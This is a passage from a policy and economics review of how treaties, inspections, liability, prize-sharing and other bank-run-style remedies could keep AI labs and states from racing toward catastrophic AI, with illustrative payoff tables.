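These dates illustrate how the model works and do not forecast how long a treaty would last, since the payoffs and the cost of monitoring are invented. The model also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a serious defeat. In its simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced level first, so the follower would gain nothing by cheating if only finishing first mattered. The model also assumes how fast computing power grows. An agreement that also limited new chips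 would delay these dates, but the model does not include one.

Deterrence can also fail because a race is too dangerous. At the scenario's estimate of an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather keep waiting than race against a cheater. Its threat to resume is therefore empty, and no amount of monitoring would at first deter a government that wanted to cheat. After 6.1 months, safety research during the pause would have reduced the danger enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation would then be possible until month 10.4.

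Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about imperfect inspection because they assume that each state would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that each would still cheat, so inspection has to create a credible risk of getting caught. Even with that risk, mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

### Who can stop a lab?

A lab's promise to hold back means little if nobody there has the power to keep it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that labs begin by publishing who can stop a training run or a model release, and who can override that decision. Each lab would name a person, give the date the arrangement took effect, provide figures that outsiders can check, and describe a stop it has used or tested, and it would also disclose if it had never stopped anything.

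They also ask each lab to publish how long it took to build a new model and how long an independent team took to check it. Each lab would state in advance which checks it must finish before its next major step. If the checks regularly took longer than the building, outsiders could see problems piling up.

One lab can do all this without waiting for the others. It would reveal how it makes decisions but nothing about how its models work, and it wouldn't have to slow down. So it would give up little by going first, whereas a lab that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals.

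Publishing a list of names is also easy, which limits what rivals can learn from it, since a determined racer could publish the same list. It would be harder to fake a stop that outsiders had seen a lab use at a loss to itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues, three of whom work on tools for reviewing such decisions, treat publication as only a first step. In their view, a contract would have to give someone outside the lab the power to stop it, and eventually a law would have to bind labs that refused to sign.

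### When openness backfires

Openness reassures a lab or state only if what it reveals is reassuring. Suppose the leader in *Agreements Have a Clock* expects a follower to need 12 months to catch up, but inspectors find that the follower has as much computing power as the leader. The follower could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring were no cheaper, the leader would refuse an agreement it might have accepted before the inspection.

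That agreement would have been unsafe even if the leader had remained ignorant, because the follower knows how many chips it has and would have known that the monitoring was too weak to deter it. An inspection that prevents such an agreement may start a race sooner, but it also keeps the leader from trusting a rival that has good reason to cheat. The harm is clearer when the inspection prevents a weak agreement that both sides would have kept, for instance because they feared AGI more than each other.

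Openness can also make a rival more dangerous by helping it catch up. In the model, 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from ideas that spread from the leader. Halving the rate of spread would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15, and faster spread would shorten it. Inspectors therefore need to report whether a lab is keeping to an agreement without passing on its training methods. Publishing who can stop a lab carries little of this risk.

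How close the rivals are may already be public. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that China is three months behind. If so, and if China could catch up only through its own research, the paper's formulas imply that the agreement in its example could begin only if China had at most about a tenth of America's computing power. If monitoring cost half as much, China could have up to about half of America's computing power.

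## Which rules and payoffs would make restraint the better choice?

Unlike inspection, which can show a lab that its rival is holding back, rules and payments can change what each lab would gain by racing. Banks have long relied on such measures to stop runs by removing depositors' reason to join them.

### How banks stop runs

In Diamond's example, 100 people have each deposited $1 in a bank, and 25 of them need their money early. The bank can prevent a run by promising to suspend withdrawals after 25 people have taken their money out. Each of the other 75 is then sure of $1.81 later, so a depositor who can wait is better off waiting, even if she sees a line outside the bank. But if 40 people turn out to need cash early, 15 of them can't withdraw it.

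A lender of last resort, usually a central bank, saves the bank from having to sell its investments early. If all 100 people withdraw $1.28 each, the bank can pay 25 of them by selling $32 of investments and borrow $96 to pay the other 75. The remaining $68 of investments grows to $136, which is enough to repay the loan.

Deposit insurance works through a government guarantee. If depositors believe it, nobody runs and the government never has to pay. But insured depositors have little reason to care how the bank invests. *Bank Runs*, a paper that extends Diamond and Dybvig's model, weighs such incentive problems against the benefit of preventing runs.

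### The same measures in an AI race

Remedies for bank runs only have to remove fear, because a depositor who can wait gains nothing by withdrawing while the others stay. A lab may want to race even if it expects the others to hold back, because it might win by racing alone.

The AI counterpart of deposit insurance would be a guaranteed share of the gains for labs that hold back. Suspending withdrawals resembles governments promising to halt all frontier development if anyone abandons restraint. The table shows the effect of such measures, assuming the usual payoffs (1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for catastrophe) and a 15% risk of catastrophe. The payment sizes are illustrative.

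| Measure | Gain from racing if the rival holds back | Gain from racing if the rival races | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.50 | 0.85 | 63% |
| The winner pays the loser 0.5 | −0.93 | 0.43 | 31% |
| An outsider pays 1 to a lab that held back and lost | −0.50 | 0 | none |
| Every racer pays a fine of 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.35 | 26% |
| Governments manage to halt half of all races | −0.25 | 0.43 | 63% |

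Compensation for labs that hold back comes closest to deposit insurance. It removes the loss from being left behind, and if it works, nobody has to pay it. But it doesn't reduce the gain from going first. A lab that put the risk at 5% would still gain 0.50 by racing alone. To restrain that lab, governments would have to fine it more than 0.50 or make the winner give up more than about 0.53.

An unreliable halt alone doesn't reduce the confidence a lab needs in its rival's restraint, because it shrinks the gain from going first and the loss from being left behind by the same proportion. It works better if breaking away also causes a loss that the lab can't recover. If that loss is 0.2, a halt that works half the time reduces the confidence needed to 33%, and one that works 80% of the time makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does.

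A binding common limit, such as a cap on computing power or the capability limits OpenAI proposed in November 2026, lowers both the gain from going first and the loss from being left behind. If the limit is fully enforced, labs need to trust the enforcer but not each other.

### When can firms slow down without a government?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines when two firms that care only about profit would develop AI no faster than safety research advances. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. Safety research advances at a fraction g of the fastest possible speed of AI development.

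If both firms race instead of keeping pace, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Keeping pace can last only if the effective rate of disaster is at least that high. A firm whose rival always races gives up more by keeping pace, (1 − g)α, so constant racing can last until the rate of disaster exceeds that amount. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these are the thresholds of 0.5 and 1.0 given earlier. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9 and the rate of disaster doesn't depend on how far AI gets ahead of safety research, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Funding safety research can therefore make restraint profitable at a much lower level of danger.

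Between the thresholds, the firms can sustain restraint by threatening to race forever if either starts racing. The threat is credible without a contract or court, because a firm's best reply to a rival that races is to race too. Below the lower threshold, no such threat works. A leader also won't wait if safety research has fallen too far behind, because waiting for it to catch up would sacrifice too much growth.

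Hidden progress weakens the threat. With the same numbers and a constant rate of disaster, the paper's formulas imply that the longest delay in detecting progress that still allows restraint is about seven times as long at a disaster rate of 0.9 as at 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside a lab could shorten the delay by reporting on models the lab has not yet deployed.

The formulas also imply that insuring the laggard against a rival's progress can make restraint harder. If that progress did less harm, with β at 0.5 instead of 1, the lower threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. Two firms that hurt each other less by advancing have more to gain from racing together.

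These firms also count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so at a rate of 0.3 they would race even if the public wanted them to slow down. A government would then have to make the danger more expensive for them or limit their speed.

### How much of the danger comes from the prize?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several labs during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make AI more capable.

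Two forces make labs go faster than would be best for them jointly. There is a contest for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives early. Each of three labs also counts only a third of the danger it creates, because the rest falls on the other two. The table shows what happens when either force is absent. (The 37 months come from the paper's formula.)

| Situation | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
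|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| One common pace, set for the labs' joint benefit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common pace lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%. Removing it after each lab counts all the danger it creates accounts for only 27 points, or 39%. The order matters because the contest and the labs' failure to count all the danger multiply each other's effects, so the average of the two shares, 65%, is a fairer measure of the contest's contribution. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%.

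These percentages can't show how much real labs care about the prize, because Gan assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to capabilities and then sets the contest's strength to produce that result. The model fails to reproduce that share if the racing period lasts less than about 13 months.

One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one lab cuts its spending on capabilities to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. This lowers the risk to 57%, achieving about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would. If the lab makes a smaller cut, its rivals may even speed up. They slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a lab keeps without winning it, where N is the number of labs. That threshold is 3 for three labs and 15 for five, so a cautious lab is less likely to start a mutual slowdown when there are more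 labs.

A pledge by all the labs wouldn't hold either, because each would gain by speeding up again. Trust can't solve that problem, which is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a bank run. Gan therefore expects little from the White House accord of September 2026, which doesn't limit speed. If audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would also race harder, and the risk would fall only to 54%. If the labs also kept to a common pace, the risk would fall to 4%.

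In the model, open publication would slow the labs as much as a common rule. If every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, each lab's research would advance everyone's AI, so a lab that hurried would gain no advantage but would still face the full increase in danger. In practice, publication comes with delays, labs keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also counts only loss of control as a danger, leaving out misuse of the published research.

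Antitrust law could hinder a common rule, though US guidance lets regulators weigh the benefits and harms of some joint standards. Gan thinks this guidance supports treating safety and pacing standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

### Would fewer competitors help?

Economists at the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University also find, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, that adding firms to the race shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can also make AGI safer if there are few enough firms.

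Limits on computing power could backfire in an industry with few firms by leaving those firms less to spend on safety. According to UChicago News, the economist Wioletta Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A government project that put safety before speed could also encourage private firms to be more careful.

In Gan's model, two racing labs face a 53% risk of catastrophe, three face 75%, and four or five face 81%. These figures assume that the number of labs doesn't change the total danger at a given pace. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

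The main objection to consolidation is that it would give the remaining labs more power. It also would not affect foreign rivals. And if labs expected a government to license only the two leading labs, they would have a new reason to hurry.

### Making the leader pay or share

Tan proposes that developers deposit money with an independent custodian before deploying AGI, and lose it if they deploy without a safety certificate. In the earlier example, AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and each side loses 9 in a catastrophe. Each side rushes to deploy first once the prize exceeds 1.25, but the two sides together expect to gain only if it exceeds 5.75. Tan calculates that a liability of 18, twice each side's loss in a catastrophe, would make these two thresholds equal.

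That calculation assumes the leader pays only if its AGI proves unsafe. Under the proposed rule, a developer without a certificate would certainly lose the deposit, so a deposit of 3.6 would have the same effect in this example. Even a deposit of that size would be enormous if the catastrophe were global. Tan acknowledges that nobody could afford the full amount, but argues that a smaller deposit would still discourage unsafe deployment.

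The stronger objection to liability is that money may matter little to a developer that expects to win everything. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends assuming that the companies are rational and believe that winning the race means deciding humanity's fate. It argues that fierce competition will lead them to prevent many ordinary accidents, but that they neglect research on catastrophic ones.

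Sharing the prize reduces both the gain from going first and the loss from coming second. In the same example, a follower guaranteed 39% of the prize would no longer push the leader to deploy too early. If each side lost 90 instead of 9 in a catastrophe, the necessary share would rise only to 49%, while the necessary deposit would rise tenfold to 36. But the winner has to keep its promise after it has won, when nobody may be strong enough to enforce it. A guaranteed share also rewards labs that contribute nothing.

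Labs may also see less value in building AGI first if they think serious dangers would remain afterward. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that an AGI that reliably does what its makers want could still cause a catastrophe if people misused it or gradually lost power to it. Persuading a lab of this would reduce what it expects to gain from going first, even without a treaty or payment.

### Helping the side left behind

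Chassang and Padro i Miquel ask whether peacekeepers should promise to end a war that has already begun. If both sides fully understand each other's situation, the promise makes war more likely, because an attacker no longer has to fear a long conflict. But if each side has private doubts about the other, the promise can preserve peace by making a surprise attack less harmful to its victim.

The table applies this to the earlier example of two labs deciding whether to abandon mutual restraint. The numbers do not come from Chassang and Padro i Miquel. The last two columns show how long the expected wait for AGI must be for restraint to last.

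| Situation | Payoff from breaking away | Payoff if both race | Payoff from being left behind | Wait needed with full knowledge | Wait needed with doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside measure | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 years | 8 years |
| Help for the side left behind | 6.5 | 3 | 2 | 6.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Each side can sabotage a rival that breaks away | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 years | 6 years |
| Sabotage mainly helps whoever strikes first | 4 | 2 | −3 | 4 years | 9 years |

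For AI, help could mean lending chips or technology to a state whose rival had abandoned restraint, much as a central bank lends to a bank in a run. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that even late help preserves peace if the victim would otherwise keep weakening relative to the attacker. It can do harm if the victim could have recovered by itself. The case for helping is therefore stronger if AGI would give the leader a growing advantage than if laggards could soon copy the technology.

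Unequal strength can also help restraint last when the two sides have doubts, because a much stronger side has little to fear from an attack and a much weaker one gains little by attacking first. Suppose both labs expect AGI in 7 years, which is too soon for two equal labs with doubts to hold back. Let the payoffs from breaking away, racing together and being left behind be 6.5, 4 and 3.5 for the stronger lab, and 3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the weaker one. The product of their losses from breaking away is 0.5 × 4 = 2, which exceeds the product of their preemptive motives, 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so restraint can last.

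This fails if the leader becomes too strong. If breaking away were worth more than 7 to the stronger lab, it would race even if it had little fear of the other. Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that the weaker side must keep enough weapons to deter an attack. An American lead over China could therefore support restraint only if China could still make breaking away unattractive to the United States.

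Threatening sabotage should favour restraint because it lowers the gain from going first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and later the AI Futures Project, have outlined how the threat of disabling or destroying data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. The main objection is that such a threat can also start a war, especially if a state mistakes a commercial data centre for an AGI project. It also makes restraint more fragile if a state that attacks first can destroy its rival's ability to respond, as the table's last row shows.

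### Who would enforce a rule between states?

A government can guarantee bank deposits because it can tax its citizens and make banks obey the law. It could limit domestic AI labs in a similar way, but nobody has that power over both the United States and China. Ferguson (*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, 2026) sees little sign of an agreement between them on AI arms control and finds that only money and physical limits constrain the race.

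An agreement has to deter states even if they think the danger is low. Suppose two states put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, which leaves them in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would gain 0.50 by racing while the other held back, so an expected penalty of 0.6 would remove the gain from going first. But a state gains 0.95 by racing if the other is racing too, so with that penalty each would still need to be 78% confident that the other would hold back. An expected penalty of more than 0.95 would make restraint the better choice whatever the other state did. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty for each one caught would have to be twice as large as the expected penalty.

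*Who's Driving?* (2025) argues that states can do better by cooperating than by breaking away if they can verify compliance, impose gradually stronger sanctions and control who enters the field. It adds that cooperation on AGI could create new benefits, whereas cooperation on nuclear weapons only limits harm. In the example, shared benefits worth more than 0.50 to each state would reduce the gain from going first as much as a penalty of that size, provided that states lost those benefits when they broke away.

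Sanctions would be easier to use against China than against the United States, because most of the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines are American allies. China would therefore have little reason to believe that anyone would punish the United States for resuming the race. The two governments might instead rely on the threat in Fudenberg and Koh's model, that either would resume racing if the other did. Each would have to notice quickly that the other had resumed and still be close enough to catch up.

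Perry World House's collection describes traditional arms control as ill-suited to AGI and proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Cartels also have an enforcement problem, because each member gains by cheating if the others comply. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* recommends starting with achievable milestones and strengthening them over time. This would limit how much a state could lose at each step by trusting its rival, but the early steps would do little to slow AI.

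The size of a penalty may matter less if leaders see defeat as intolerable. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. Such officials would probably accept sanctions too. If AGI gave its owner decisive power, other states could not punish the winner afterwards, so they would have to act while a state that had abandoned restraint still needed foreign chips, equipment and customers.
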